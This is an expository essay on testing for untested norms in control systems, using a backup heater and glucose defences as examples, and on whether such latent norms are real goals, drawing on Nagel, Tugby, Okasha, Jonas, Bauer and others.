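A weak disturbance may not reveal a norm. If a building cools to 14 °C without any resistance, that rules out a minimum norm above 14 °C but not one of 12 °C, such as the backup heater's. The experimenter also has to switch off the main system, or it will correct the disturbance before the backup responds. For the same reason, researchers studying the other defences against low blood glucose had to keep insulin from falling.

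A strong disturbance can also hide a norm, because a heater already at full power cannot counteract further cooling. Kennaway points out that forcing a controlled variable to a particular value means overpowering the controller, which may reveal little about how the controller normally works.

The speed of a disturbance matters as much as its size. When Kennaway made the disturbance vary much faster than his simulated controllers could respond, the usual pattern of correlations disappeared. The integral heater also can't keep up with fast disturbances. If the outside temperature swings ten degrees above and below its average once a day, the room's temperature swings by about 1.3 degrees each way. If the outside temperature went through the same swing every six minutes, the room's temperature would swing by almost the full ten degrees, assuming the room warmed and cooled without delay.

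The test can also pick out a variable that merely accompanies the controlled one, as the position of the steering wheel did at first. Room temperature is another example, since a candle beside the thermostat makes the furnace run less while the rest of the room cools. Kennaway remarks that someone who noticed only the candle and the furnace might look for a part that detects candles. The solution is to find a disturbance that stops the two variables from changing together. This is difficult with body weight, because weight, fat and lean tissue often change together.

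Passive stability is perhaps the easiest to mistake for control. The surrounding earth keeps a deep cellar near 12 °C all year. If someone blows cold air in for an hour, the temperature may barely change, and an experimenter who ignored the heat stored in the walls would predict a much larger drop. Kennaway compares passive stability to a ball in a bowl. A steady push moves the ball a little way up the side, where gravity balances the push, and the ball stays there as long as the push lasts. An integral controller would bring it all the way back despite the push.

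A proportional controller also leaves a lasting error, so a lasting displacement does not prove that stability is passive. Looking for a source of energy and a sensor is more useful. Cutting the electricity or covering the thermostat would change how a heated room responded to cold air, but would not affect the cellar. Kennaway counts a system as a controller only if it uses a source of energy to hold its variable, which excludes a nail that keeps a board in place.

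When one control loop sets the norm of another, an experimenter may need to disturb one without the other. Powers suggests a crosswind, which pushes the car sideways without turning the steering wheel. A brief tug acts on the wheel directly and meets resistance before the car has visibly moved. The experimenter can also push on the wheel while a separate force keeps the car in its lane. The driver then sees no error in the car's position and has no reason to choose a new wheel position, so any resistance comes from the loop that controls the wheel.

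Finally, the test may change the system. Powers expects that a driver who can no longer see the road will start to control the wheel's position instead, so blocking one sense can create a new controlled variable. Repeating a test to confirm a result can also change the result. In the glucose experiments, a single afternoon of low glucose weakened the defences that researchers measured the next morning.

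### Disturbance, inspection and history as evidence

An electrician could compare the two buildings without cooling either. The dials of both thermostats read 12 °C, and tracing the wires would reveal the cut. Inspection can give good evidence about a norm without stressing it, if the investigator understands the mechanism. Inspecting an organism is much harder. Kennaway notes that it is easy to show that mammals control their deep body temperature but harder to find the mechanism that senses it. An implicit norm has no dial to read, so the investigator must calculate it from the whole arrangement, and a mistake about one part could make the answer badly wrong. Even a complete diagram may not show that a relay has rusted or that the heater is too weak for a hard frost.

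An engineer can test all of this at once by disturbing the system, without knowing how it works. If she switches off the main heating on a freezing night and the building stays at 12 °C, the sensor, wiring and heater must all be working well enough for that night. But different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, no experiment that changed only a person's weight could show whether the brain stores a target weight, though inspecting the brain might.

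Sometimes a partial disturbance is enough. Holding a bag of ice against the backup thermostat would cool its sensor below 12 °C while the building stayed warm. If the heater came on, that would show that the sensor, switch and wire work, but not whether the heater could keep the building at 12 °C. The norm would still have been under strain for the first time, because the sensed temperature had fallen below it.

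A system's history can also be evidence of a norm. The plans for both buildings specify a backup that starts at 12 °C, so an investigator can learn from them what to look for and how cold the building must get in a proper test. But the plans cannot show that an electrician later cut a wire. Investigators typically know what a machine is supposed to control, as Kennaway says, but they have to infer this for an organism, often from its evolution. Natural selection favours a defence only if it helps survival or reproduction, so even if a well-fed person has never needed a defence, their ancestors may have needed it many times. This is only weak evidence that the person has the defence, because plausible histories are easy to invent, some traits are by-products of others, and a mutation or an injury can remove an inherited response, just as the electrician disabled the heater.

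Testing similar systems is often a good compromise. If a manufacturer cools a hundred heaters from the same batch and all of them switch on at 12 °C, an untested one from that batch probably will too. Most people know about their own defences against low glucose through this kind of inference, from tests on volunteers. The inference is only as reliable as the systems are similar, and some responses, such as the one to low oxygen, differ widely between people. Tests in other buildings would also miss a fault particular to one building, such as a cut wire.

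The only direct way to show that an individual system opposes a disturbance is to disturb it, and after that its norm is no longer untested. If a backup heater passes a test after thirty idle years, the test shows that it works now. Concluding that it would also have worked ten years ago requires records or an inspection showing that nobody has repaired it since. Systems that learn or reorganise themselves might acquire a norm during the test, so their response to the first disturbance is important. In Powers's experiments, clear evidence of control did not appear until people had almost finished learning the task. An intact backup heater comes on the first time the temperature at its thermostat falls below 12 °C, whereas a system that begins to resist only after several disturbances may not have had the norm before the test.

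## Whether an untested norm is a real goal

The intact backup heater differs from the one with the cut wire before anyone tests them. Philosophers disagree about whether that difference gives the intact heater a goal during the thirty years it does nothing.

### Accounts based on what a system would do

Between 1947 and 1961, Richard Braithwaite, Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel each tried to explain goal-directedness without relying on notions such as purpose or intention, so that one account could cover both a hunting falcon and a thermostat. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, follows Nagel in calling this approach the system-property theory. On this theory, a system is goal-directed because of how its parts work together now, regardless of its history or what its designer intended.

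The British philosopher Braithwaite focused on plasticity. Behaviour is plastic if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) gives the example of a rat that finds the food at the centre of a maze from any entrance. For Braithwaite, behaviour is more plastic if it would reach the outcome in a wider range of conditions, including some that may never arise.

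Sommerhoff, who wrote on theoretical biology, called his central notion directive correlation. For example, a heater might follow an outdoor thermometer to hold a building at 12 °C. Its output is directively correlated with the building's heat loss if a different outdoor temperature, within some range, would have changed both and they would still have matched. A heater stuck at an output that happens to suit today's weather would fail this condition, even though it behaves identically today.

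Nagel, an American philosopher, considered a system in some state G, such as blood that is 90 per cent water, and changes that would take the system out of G if nothing else in it changed. On his account, the system is directed toward G if, when such changes occur, its other parts change in ways that keep it in G or bring it back. A system that can compensate for a wider range of changes is more strongly directed. Tugby points out in *Teleology* that Nagel himself describes the blood hypothetically, saying that the kidneys, muscles and skin would have acted differently if more or less water had entered it.

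Nagel's range for a backup heater depends on how much warming it can supply. If it can supply up to m degrees, it can hold the building at 12 °C with the main system off as long as the outside temperature is no lower than 12 − m. That limit is −18 °C when m is 30 and −3 °C when m is 15. The heater with the cut wire supplies no warming, so it can't compensate for anything. On Nagel's account, then, only the intact heater has a goal, and the thirty idle years don't change this.

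Kodaj defines goals in terms of dispositions, which are properties defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. A thing has the goal of reaching a state if it has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach it, where "persistent" means that it corrects its course when something gets in the way. Fragility is also a disposition. A wine glass that sits in a cupboard until somebody melts it down was fragile the whole time, even though it never broke. On this view a latent goal is just as real, and cold air doesn't create the backup heater's goal, just as a fall doesn't create a glass's fragility.

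### Systems that seem too simple to have goals

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that such definitions were too broad. He criticised the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth and colleagues on many points, including its test for purpose, its definition of behaviour and its claim that a system may reach a final condition. Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that he seemed to object to almost everything in the paper.

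The 1943 paper defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Taylor noted that a still object would then show behaviour whenever things moved around it. This is awkward for the definition, but it would let an idle heater count as behaving while the air around it warms and cools. The idea of a final condition fits a torpedo, whose run ends when it hits its target, much better than it fits a thermostat, whose work has no natural end.

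Taylor also discussed a pendulum, which swings back to rest after a gust of wind disturbs it. Nagel later considered a marble in a bowl, which has the same passive stability as Kennaway's ball. The marble seems plastic and persistent, but it regulates nothing. If the marble has a goal, goals are so common that whether a backup heater has one hardly matters.

One reply is to accept that the marble has a goal to a very low degree. Tugby takes this option seriously, since the marble recovers only within the narrow limits of the bowl, whereas a homing missile can handle a much wider range of disturbances. Rosenblueth and Wiener would probably have agreed. In their 1950 reply, they counted a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as goal-directed, although the 1943 paper had used an ordinary roulette wheel as its example of a purposeless machine.

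Nagel preferred to exclude the marble by requiring that the variables that jointly keep a system in its goal state be able to vary independently. A Watt governor and its steam engine meet this condition, because once they are disconnected, the engine can run at any speed while the governor's arms turn at any other. The marble does not meet it, because the laws of motion fix both the force that displaces it and the force that restores it, so the two cannot be separated.

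Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls Nagel's condition somewhat obscure, but it gives sensible results for heating. In the building with the cut wire, the temperature can be 20 °C or 6 °C while the backup stays off, so the temperature and the backup's output are independent until a wire connects them. By contrast, a tank of wax that sets at 12 °C gives off heat as it sets, and could hold a cooling building near 12 °C until it was all solid. Nobody could disconnect that heat from the temperature, because the setting point and the release of heat are both properties of the wax.

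Kodaj argues that the marble was never persistent. If somebody puts barriers in the bowl, the marble gets stuck behind one, while a rat would find another way round. But the backup heater has only one wire and one heating element, so it has no alternative either if somebody blocks them. Kodaj's reply may therefore exclude thermostats along with marbles. Kennaway's requirement that a controller use a source of energy to hold its variable separates thermostats from marbles better, but it concerns the mechanism, not the pattern of behaviour.

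Rosenblueth and Wiener thought an observer could confirm a system's goal by putting it in different situations and watching what it did. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical controls steered the car instead of a human being. But if the man never comes, the car stays parked and behaves like any other parked car. To test for the goal, the observer has to put a man on the road, and until then the goal consists only in what the car would do if one came.

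### Goals that nothing reaches

In a second paper in 1950, Taylor drew attention to behaviour whose goal never comes about. The American philosopher Israel Scheffler developed the problem over the next decade or so. In one of his examples, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but no mouse appears. It is hard to explain how the cat is trying to catch a mouse with theories that identify a goal from past successes. Theories that don't require success face what Scheffler called the difficulty of multiple goals, because the crouching is equally consistent with an attempt to catch a bird. Tugby stresses that this is more than a shortage of evidence, because if behaviour is all that gives the cat a goal, there is no fact about which goal it has.

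Theories that rely on feedback from a target have a further problem when the target doesn't exist. Okasha's example is a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. A thermostat avoids this problem because its signal comes from the room's temperature, and a room always has some temperature.

The cat tries and fails to catch a mouse, whereas the backup heater's building has stayed above 12 °C for thirty years without the heater ever running. That record still doesn't determine what the heater's norm is.

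The obvious remedy is to appeal to what would happen in other circumstances, as the philosopher Andrew Woodfield noticed in 1976. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it. Scheffler had already seen a difficulty with this, because the cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream. Similarly, a heater would maintain 15 °C if somebody turned its dial to 15 °C, but that isn't its norm now. We can rule out that case by keeping the heater as it is, including its dial setting, and varying only the surroundings. This doesn't help with the cat, because it already likes cream.

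But latent goals are in one respect an easier case than the one Scheffler raised. He wanted to know the goal of one particular act, the cat's crouching. An idle heater performs no act that needs explaining, so the only question is what it would do if the building cooled. Likewise, the cat can be ready both to chase mice and to drink cream, and neither is evidence against the other.

Kodaj discusses another version of the problem involving by-products. If a rat always defecates after feeding, behaviour that reliably leads to feeding also seems to be directed toward defecating. He replies that an experimenter can arrange for the rat to reach the food without the by-product. The same method works on the backup heater, which also protects the water pipes from frost. If a plumber drains the pipes, the heater still comes on at 12 °C, so protecting them may be its function but is not its norm. Some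 accompaniments cannot be removed, such as the faint gravitational pull between the rat and its food, and Kodaj sets these aside as background conditions. He admits that the precise solution is far from obvious, but points out that fragility has the same problem, because the pieces of a broken glass also attract one another.

### Conditions that spoil the test

Tugby mainly argues that defining goals by counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if things were different, raises a set of problems already known from the study of dispositions. The simplest analysis of a disposition equates it with one such statement. For example, a wire is live if and only if current would flow through a conductor that touched it. In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, that switches off the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live until a conductor touches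 it, but current would not flow if one did.

Goals can be "finkish" in the same way. Tugby imagines that just as the mouse appears, the cat's owner puts down some salmon, and the cat loses interest in the mouse. Even so, the cat had been waiting for a mouse. In 1981, Lowell Nissen used such cases against Nagel, including one in which a person has the goal of lifting a heavy weight but would pull a muscle at once and have to stop.

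In 1997 David Lewis proposed revising the analysis so that a thing's disposition depends on what it would do if it kept, for long enough, the internal property that underlies the disposition. This deals with devices that alter the thing itself, but not with what philosophers call antidotes or masks, which leave it unaltered and block the effect. For example, a uranium pile above its critical mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent the reaction by absorbing radiation. An object can also behave as if it had a disposition it lacks. Lewis described a styrofoam dish that makes an annoying noise when struck. A man nearby who hates the noise would tear the dish apart, so it would break if struck even though it isn't fragile.

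Each of these cases has a counterpart in the two buildings.

| Case | Set-up | Would the heater come on if the building fell below 12 °C? | Does it seem to have the norm while the building is at 20 °C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fink | The wire is whole, but a device would cut it if the building cooled to 13 °C | No | Yes |
| Reverse fink | The wire is cut, but a device would join it if the building cooled to 13 °C | Yes | No |
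| Mask | The wire is whole, but any frost hard enough to cool the building would also bring down the power line | No | Yes |
| Imitation | The wire is cut, but a caretaker who hates the cold would work the heater by hand to keep the building at 12 °C | Yes | No |

The breathing response to low oxygen offers a natural example of masking. Weil and colleagues found that lowering carbon dioxide greatly weakened this response in their volunteers, presumably without harming the sensors or nerves.

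Adding a proviso such as "if nothing interferes" does not seem to help. Woodfield considered one that excluded obstacles. Nobody could list every possible obstacle, and a general definition seems to fail in one of two ways. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the proviso is trivial, because "the heater would come on unless something stopped it" is just as true of the heater with the cut wire. If an obstacle is anything that frustrates the system's goal, the definition is circular, because it uses the word "goal", which it was meant to explain. A proviso about "ideal conditions" is circular too. Scheffler also described a dog that paws at the door of a cave in which it is trapped. Tugby adds bitter cold outside, which might make the dog stay in once somebody opened the door. To call the cold less than ideal, we would already have to know that the dog's goal was to get out.

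David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's more recent proposal requires only that a thing respond in a suitable proportion of cases. That would allow for an occasional salmon or power cut. It does less well if every hard frost brings down the power line. Tugby notes that critics suspect that this proposal, too, is trivial.

These problems seem manageable for an engineered controller. An engineer can specify the conditions without mentioning a goal: the power is on, the wiring stays as it is, the sensor is at the same temperature as the building, nobody is working the heater by hand, and it is no colder than −18 °C outside. Under those conditions the intact heater would hold 12 °C and the other would not, which is neither trivial nor circular. But the answer depends on what the specification includes. If we count the caretaker as part of the system, the system does defend 12 °C. A cat or a person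 has no such specification, and Tugby's objection is much stronger there. Even so, he does not claim to have proved that every counterfactual analysis must fail.

### Goals as powers

Tugby himself suggests that dispositions explain counterfactuals rather than consisting in them. Many philosophers who gave up on analysing dispositions came to regard them as powers, real and irreducible properties directed by nature at some outcome whether or not it ever occurs. Being goal-directed would then mean having a plastic and persistent power of the kind found in complex systems. This agrees with the last column of the table. The intact heater has its power at 20 °C even if a device would later destroy it or a fallen power line would block it, while the other heater only appears to have one because of the caretaker.

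Kodaj doubts that powers amount to goals. An electron has the power to repel other electrons, but it doesn't repel them for the sake of anything. Requiring plasticity and persistence partly answers this objection, though Tugby admits that if the threshold for these is low enough, most or all powers would count as goal-directed.

Impossible goals are another difficulty, which Tugby leaves open. Suppose somebody sets a thermostat to 90 °C in a building whose heater can raise the temperature by only 25 degrees. The heater will run constantly, always correcting toward 90 °C, so the system has that norm. But it is hard to see how the system could have the power to reach that temperature.

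It is also unclear what an irreducible power would explain in a simple controller. Tugby asks what makes the relevant counterfactuals true. The natural answer for the dog is its goal, but for the backup heater an electrician can point to the thermostat, the wire and the heating element. The thermostat's metal may bend because of powers of its own, but those powers are not directed at 12 °C. Tugby holds that a higher-level power can rest on lower-level ones without reducing to them, but the heater gives little reason to think so.

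Kodaj's definitions allow the heater to have a real goal that is not a fundamental feature of the world. He reserves "spooky teleology" for plastic and persistent dispositions that cannot be reduced to the properties of a system's parts or of other things. If the heater's disposition is persistent enough to count as a goal, that goal is ordinary rather than spooky.

### Beer's maxim

Some people judge a system by what it does and ignore what it might do. The British management consultant Stafford Beer coined the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. He opposed reading a system's purpose from the intentions of those who design, run or promote it, and saw no point in claiming that its purpose is to do something it constantly fails to do. One of his examples was a car company that was slow to move spare parts between repair shops. The company might have seen this as a way to tie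 up less money in parts, but Beer, waiting for his car, saw a system for not supplying them. He accepted that his examples might be absurd, but thought they supported the idea that an observer attributes the purpose to the system.

Neither backup heater has ever warmed anything, so on a strict reading of Beer's maxim, either both have no purpose or both have the purpose of taking up space. But Beer's argument is about constant failure, and neither heater has failed, because neither has been needed. The maxim therefore gives no reason to judge the heater with the cut wire differently from the intact one until the main system breaks down.

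The word "does" can also cover what something would do. In this sense, a smoke alarm sounds when there is smoke, even if there has never been any. The intact heater then does something and the other does not, but the maxim has become another appeal to hypothetical behaviour. It is still good advice about evidence, since both sets of plans describe a working backup and only one building has one. Nagel rejected a rival account partly because observers can't see the internal program it relies on. Okasha makes the related point against him that how people find out whether something has a goal is different from what gives it one.

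### Projection and inner representation

Okasha concludes that attempts to make the system-property theory work have arguably failed. He argues that no version can at once exclude the marble, pick out a unique goal, and allow for goals that a system never reaches or whose object doesn't exist. He grants that considering hypothetical behaviour may help, but thinks it is better to look directly at what is inside the system.

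He also questions, more basically, whether goal-directed processes form a natural kind, a class whose members share something that science can study. Biologists outside neuroscience and psychology seldom use the term "goal-directed". The supposed class includes a tadpole's development, a salmon's migration and the running of an engine, and understanding one doesn't help us understand how the others work. Psychological studies also suggest that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. Perhaps these cases are alike only in seeming to us as if something were aiming at a result, and goals are something we project onto the world. The two heaters would still differ, because whether a wire is cut does not depend on how anyone reacts to it. Projection could explain why we call the intact heater's readiness a goal, but the readiness would be a fact about the heater.

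Okasha thinks the most promising alternative is that goal-directed systems contain an inner state that represents the goal and helps cause the process that leads to it. This representation need not be conscious. In 1979 Fred Adams suggested that the position of a thermostat's dial could be such a state, but Tugby doubts that anything so simple can represent anything except metaphorically.

Suppose that a dial can represent a temperature. Both backup dials read 12 °C, so representation alone would give both heaters the same goal. The dial on the severed circuit can't make its heater do anything, and the intact heater's dial hasn't caused any heating either, because that heater hasn't yet run. Okasha's causal requirement therefore separates the two only if it counts the fact that the intact dial *would* control the heating if the building cooled. A representation may settle which goal a system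 has, but whether an idle system has that goal at all still depends on what it would do.

Implicit norms are a harder case for this view, because no part of the system records them. Suppose somebody replaces the backup's thermostat with a metal strip and a fixed contact that close the circuit at 12 °C. If a goal requires a representation, the heater loses its goal when the dial is removed, although it would still warm the building in the same way. Okasha leaves open whether all physiological processes involve representation, and he would accept that the traditional class of goal-directed things might split into different kinds. But whether a homeostatic system has a goal seems not to depend on whether it has a dial. The dispositional account treats the two thermostats alike, provided that someone can specify the conditions under which each would act.

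## Whose goal it is: the designer's, evolution's or the system's own

A norm can be real without belonging to the system that holds it. The building's owners paid for a backup heater to protect the building from the cold, so the goal of 12 °C may be theirs, and the heater may only carry it out. The philosopher Hans Jonas raised this objection to cybernetics in the early 1950s, arguing that a machine can carry out a purpose without having one.

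### The pilot and the torpedo

In *Naturalized Teleology*, Sachs reconstructs Jonas's argument about a torpedo. When a pilot inside the torpedo steers it toward a ship, the purpose is hers and the torpedo is her instrument. If she is replaced by a device that connects the torpedo's sensors to its rudder, the purpose still belongs to a person. Jonas saw no reason to think that the device, a machine part like the others, had a purpose, or that the torpedo as a whole had acquired one.

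Jonas thought feedback might be necessary for purpose but was not sufficient. Animals act because of what they need. They have some independence from their surroundings but must keep drawing on them to stay alive, a condition Jonas called "needful freedom". A torpedo has no needs, so if it misses, the people who fired it have failed but the torpedo is no worse off.

The cyberneticists' claim that the torpedo's purpose is intrinsic is a partial reply. If the crew changed their minds after firing, the torpedo would still correct its course toward the ship. The backup heater would likewise come on at 12 °C even if everyone who wanted a warm building had moved away. So a goal can start with somebody's wishes and then continue without them. This shows that the torpedo's own mechanism now determines its goal, but it doesn't answer Jonas's point, because it doesn't show that reaching the goal matters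 to the torpedo.

Jonas also argued that we could never discover need through physics alone. An observer who knew every physical law and nothing else would see only particles where we see an animal. He thought we recognise need in other creatures because we are alive and know it from our own case. Critics object that this projects human self-knowledge onto all living things. Jonas's argument also helps little with an untested norm, because nobody can feel that their body is ready to release adrenaline.

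### Norms set by a user and norms set inside

Powers distinguished machines from organisms by where the norm comes from. Engineers usually build a control system so that a user can set its norm, and their diagrams show this norm, called the reference, entering from outside. Powers argued that an organism's reference comes from inside. Other people can disturb what the organism senses, but they can't set its reference directly.

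This explains why a thermostat's 20 °C seems to be the householder's goal, but it doesn't distinguish machines from organisms. Aoki and colleagues built a control circuit into living bacteria and could then raise or lower its norm with chemicals, while nobody can adjust a metal-strip thermostat with a fixed contact inside a sealed case. And when a room thermostat sets the water temperature for a boiler, the boiler's norm comes from another part of the heating system.

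Powers's hierarchy of control loops ends in reference values that the organism inherited, so the organism didn't choose its most basic norms, just as a thermostat doesn't choose its set point. To say whose norms they are, we need to know how the organism came to have them or what they do for it now.

### Norms from natural selection

Many philosophers ground biological norms in evolutionary history. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe the standard version, on which a trait's function is the effect it had during natural selection. For example, the adrenaline response to low blood glucose presumably exists because it helped ancestors survive when their glucose fell. Its function is therefore to raise glucose, and the response should start at roughly the glucose level that served those ancestors. The goal belongs to the organism, though evolutionary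 history determines what it is, and calling it evolution's goal is only a figure of speech because evolution has no wishes.

An unstressed norm poses little difficulty for this account. Suppose that only one person in a hundred ever needs a certain defence, and that anyone who needs it and lacks it dies childless. People with a broken version then leave 1 per cent fewer children on average. If children simply inherit one version or the other, the ratio of broken to working versions falls after a hundred generations to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of what it was. Selection can therefore preserve a defence that most people never use. If no ancestor ever needed the defence, however, selection can't have favoured it for that effect. And once a population stops needing a defence, mutations can disable it without reducing the number of children people leave.

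The selection account also applies to mechanisms that don't work. A person without working nerves from the carotid chemoreceptors will not breathe harder in thin air. A selectionist can still say that the response is missing, because human bodies have it as a result of selection. Someone who considers only what this person's body would do has no obvious way to say so.

Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio object that evolution presupposes organisms. Sachs builds on this, arguing that selection acts on populations of creatures that are already active on their own behalf, so it can explain why they have particular traits but not why living things have goals at all. A selectionist can reply that selection was never meant to explain why living things have goals. Selection requires things that vary, reproduce and inherit, which doesn't assume goals unless reproducing already counts as pursuing one.

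A harder case is an exact copy of a person that comes together by accident. When the copy's glucose falls, its adrenaline rises just as the original's does. But the copy has no ancestors, so on the selection account its response has no function. Some selectionists accept this conclusion, but it is awkward because the copy would die without glucose like anyone else, and Jonas tied purpose to need.

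### Norms from a system's own upkeep

The upkeep account bases norms on what an organism needs now. Moreno, Mossio, Maël Montévil and Leonardo Bich developed this account, which they call the organisational approach. Sachs believes Jonas was right about early cybernetics but that this approach answers his objection.

Its central idea is the closure of constraints. A constraint is a structure that limits and channels a flow of matter or energy, such as a membrane, an enzyme or a blood vessel. A cell's membrane keeps its enzymes together, and the enzymes direct the reactions that make new membrane. A system has closure when each of its constraints depends on at least one other and helps maintain at least one other. The system still needs a flow of matter and energy from outside, without which its constraints would decay. A candle flame has only part of this organisation. Its heat melts wax,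 which rises up the wick and feeds the flame, but the flame doesn't make the wick.

In 2017 Mossio and Bich argued that the goal of a system with closure is its own existence, because the system's activity helps produce the conditions that activity depends on. This gives a scientific sense to needful freedom. Closure partly shields an organism from changes around it, but the organism still needs energy and materials from its surroundings. The torpedo lacks closure because its feedback loop does nothing to build or repair the structure that carries its signals.

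On this account, the norms of glucose regulation belong to the organism. The brain needs the glucose that the pancreas and liver keep available, and it controls the breathing and eating that keep those organs alive. Barandiaran and Rama, who work in the same tradition, say that each part of the body needs the others to work at a suitable rate. That rate depends on the state of the other parts, so someone who has hardly drunk anything in hot weather needs water sooner than someone who drank an hour ago.

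A defence that has never acted is harder to accommodate. The body feeds and repairs the cells that would carry it out, but the defence has not yet helped maintain the body. So far it resembles a harmless cyst, which the body also feeds without being maintained by it.

A defender could point to other work the same cells do. Schwartz and colleagues suspected that adrenaline makes small corrections even when glucose is within its normal range. This work by the cells explains why they belong to the organism, but it isn't a basis for a separate norm that has never taken effect.

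Considering a longer period might help, since a defence that is idle this year may be needed in the next famine, but some people die without ever needing it. For them, the only period certain to include its use extends back to their ancestors, which makes the account partly historical. The account would then also lose its advantage in the case of the accidental copy.

It seems better to count readiness as a contribution. The rest of the body relies on the defence because a shortage would trigger it, and it would then help keep the body alive. This excludes the cyst. It also excludes accidental benefits, such as a thick layer of fat that would stop a knife, because the fat doesn't respond to the knife. The drawback is that current upkeep no longer grounds the norm by itself. The account also has to rely on what would happen in other circumstances, which raises the problems of masks and finks.

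More generally, Sachs says in a footnote that it isn't entirely clear why adding further mutual constraints should turn a self-organising system, like the flame, into a self-determining one. If the two differ only in degree, having goals of one's own may also be a matter of degree.

### Bauer's counteractive constraints

Bauer (2015), in *Normative Characterization in Biological and Cognitive Explanations*, starts his account of norms from human judgement and does not ground them in history or survival. If a rule requires clear fire exits, a blocked exit is wrong, and judging it wrong is normally a reason to clear it. Natural systems make no such judgements, but some have a counterpart, which consists of a state they can leave and an arrangement that tends to bring them back to it.

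Suppose a system has three states, A, B and C, and is always equally likely to be in any of them at the next step. It spends a third of its time in A. A preventive constraint rules out B and C, so the system never leaves A. A counteractive constraint allows the system to reach B or C but always returns it to A at the next step, so it spends 60 per cent of its time in A.

Bauer finds norms only where there are counteractive constraints. A preventive constraint has no further effect on a system that gets past it. A counteractive constraint corrects a system that is in the wrong state, so being in that state has consequences. In the mine, the rock prevents the air from cooling, while the working thermostat would counteract any cooling that happened anyway, so only the thermostat gives the air's temperature a norm.

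On Bauer's account, a system can therefore have a norm that has never been tested. Whether the system is stable depends on the constraints in place at the time, so it need never make a correction. The norm lasts from when the mechanism is complete until somebody disables it, so the heater with the cut wire has no norm.

He accepts this consequence for living things too. A flatworm's light-sensitive cells make it move out of the open and into cover. On his view, being in the open is incorrect for the worm because this mechanism would move it, not because a predator might eat it. The danger explains why flatworms have the mechanism. If somebody disabled the mechanism, being in the open would no longer be incorrect, though the worm would be in more danger.

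Most people would say that the worm is then worse off and that something has gone wrong. Bauer answers that "bad for the worm" means only that its chances of survival are lower. If survival were literally a norm for all living things, something would have to enforce it, and he finds nothing in biology that does. An upkeep theorist would say that the organism's own organisation enforces it. That is partly right, since many of the organism's parts correct changes that would otherwise kill it. But nothing brings a dead organism back to life, so survival itself is not a state that anything restores.

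These accounts disagree about whether it is a fault when low glucose weakens the body's defences against it. If an episode of low glucose lowers the level at which a person with diabetes begins to feel symptoms, then for Bauer the lower level is simply that defence's new norm. On an upkeep account the shift is a fault, because the brain seems to need about as much glucose as before. A selectionist would probably also call it a fault, unless the ability to shift had helped our ancestors, who didn't inject insulin.

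Bauer's account is better for establishing that a norm exists than for identifying whose it is. If selection corrects any departure from equal numbers of males and females, that ratio is a norm of the population, even if no animal has it as a goal. He also allows norms in non-living things, which would seem to include a marble in a bowl. He suggests that physicists seldom speak of norms because stable systems are not the core of their subject. His account is therefore useful for identifying what a system corrects, but it is a weak answer to Jonas's question about what the system needs.

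### Failure and mistakes

Two proposals from 2025 connect goals more closely with getting things right or wrong. Barandiaran and Rama reject the idea that a goal is just the state a system settles into, because whatever the system ended up doing would count as success, and every organism's final goal would be death.

One account of goal-directed behaviour requires that the behaviour start in relation to a goal and be able to adjust to disturbances or switch to another method. Success or failure must also affect what the agent does next. After success it turns to something else, and after failure it tries again, changes its method or gives up in favour of another goal. The account is applied to infants of 8 to 12 months who have repeatedly found a toy in one place. When an experimenter visibly hides it in a second place and makes them wait a few seconds, they often search the first place again.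 Right after the mistake they look more at the people around them, which suggests that they noticed the failure.

A machine that merely halts shows no such sign, whether it has finished its task or failed. Barandiaran and Rama grant that such a machine can be directed toward a goal its designer assigned, but they deny that it has purposes of its own, because only an agent that maintains itself can have those. Their conclusion is close to Jonas's, but it rests on the machine's organisation and behaviour, which other people can examine, rather than on our experience of being alive.

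Most of their requirements for goal-directed behaviour concern what an agent could do, so it can meet them without actually doing it. But the behaviour must have started, so a defence that has never begun to act is not yet goal-directed behaviour on their account. It can still fall under a norm, because they also describe a "virtual" range of standards for how each part of the body should work under different conditions, including conditions that may never arise.

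Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, aim to describe goal-directed activity before asking what explains it, so they leave open whether it requires intentions, learning or a genetic programme. They hold that such activity must be reliable, accurate, timely and effective, and that it must happen when the organism needs it and not at other times.

Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, detect injuries indirectly, by responding to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury exposes. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker. A marker allows a fast response but makes mistakes possible. If platelets meet the same sequence on a fatty deposit in an artery, they may form a clot where there is no injury and block the artery. Similarly, the temperature of a thermostat's metal strip is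 a marker for the temperature of the room.

On this view, doing nothing can be correct. Platelets in an undamaged vessel meet their standard by not forming a clot. The heater with the cut wire also stays off at all the right times, but for Hill and colleagues correctness depends on the potential for effective action, which that heater lacks. They test whether a part contributes to a goal by altering or removing it and seeing whether the outcome changes. As with the backup heater, this test works on an idle defence only if investigators first create a need for that defence.

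Hill and colleagues also describe a goal with several sources. A young male zebra finch learns his song by imitating his father and practises it thousands of times. Some neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, are more active when his attempt is closer to his father's song. His ability to learn presumably evolved, and the model came from his father, but the comparison takes place in his own brain. He practises towards this standard long before he sings to attract a mate.

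### Four cases compared

The selection, upkeep and counteractive accounts agree about glucose regulation, at least when it works normally. They disagree about thermostats, tumours and robots.

| | Natural selection | Upkeep | Counteractive constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no norm of its own, unless the copying of successful designs counts as selection | no norm of its own, because a warm room does not maintain the thermostat | a norm for the room's temperature |
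| Glucose regulation | a norm based on what helped ancestors | a norm based on what the body needs | a norm at whatever level the body corrects toward |
| Self-maintaining tumour | perhaps its own norms, from competition among cells | its own norms, if it counts as a separate system | a norm for anything its feedback would restore |
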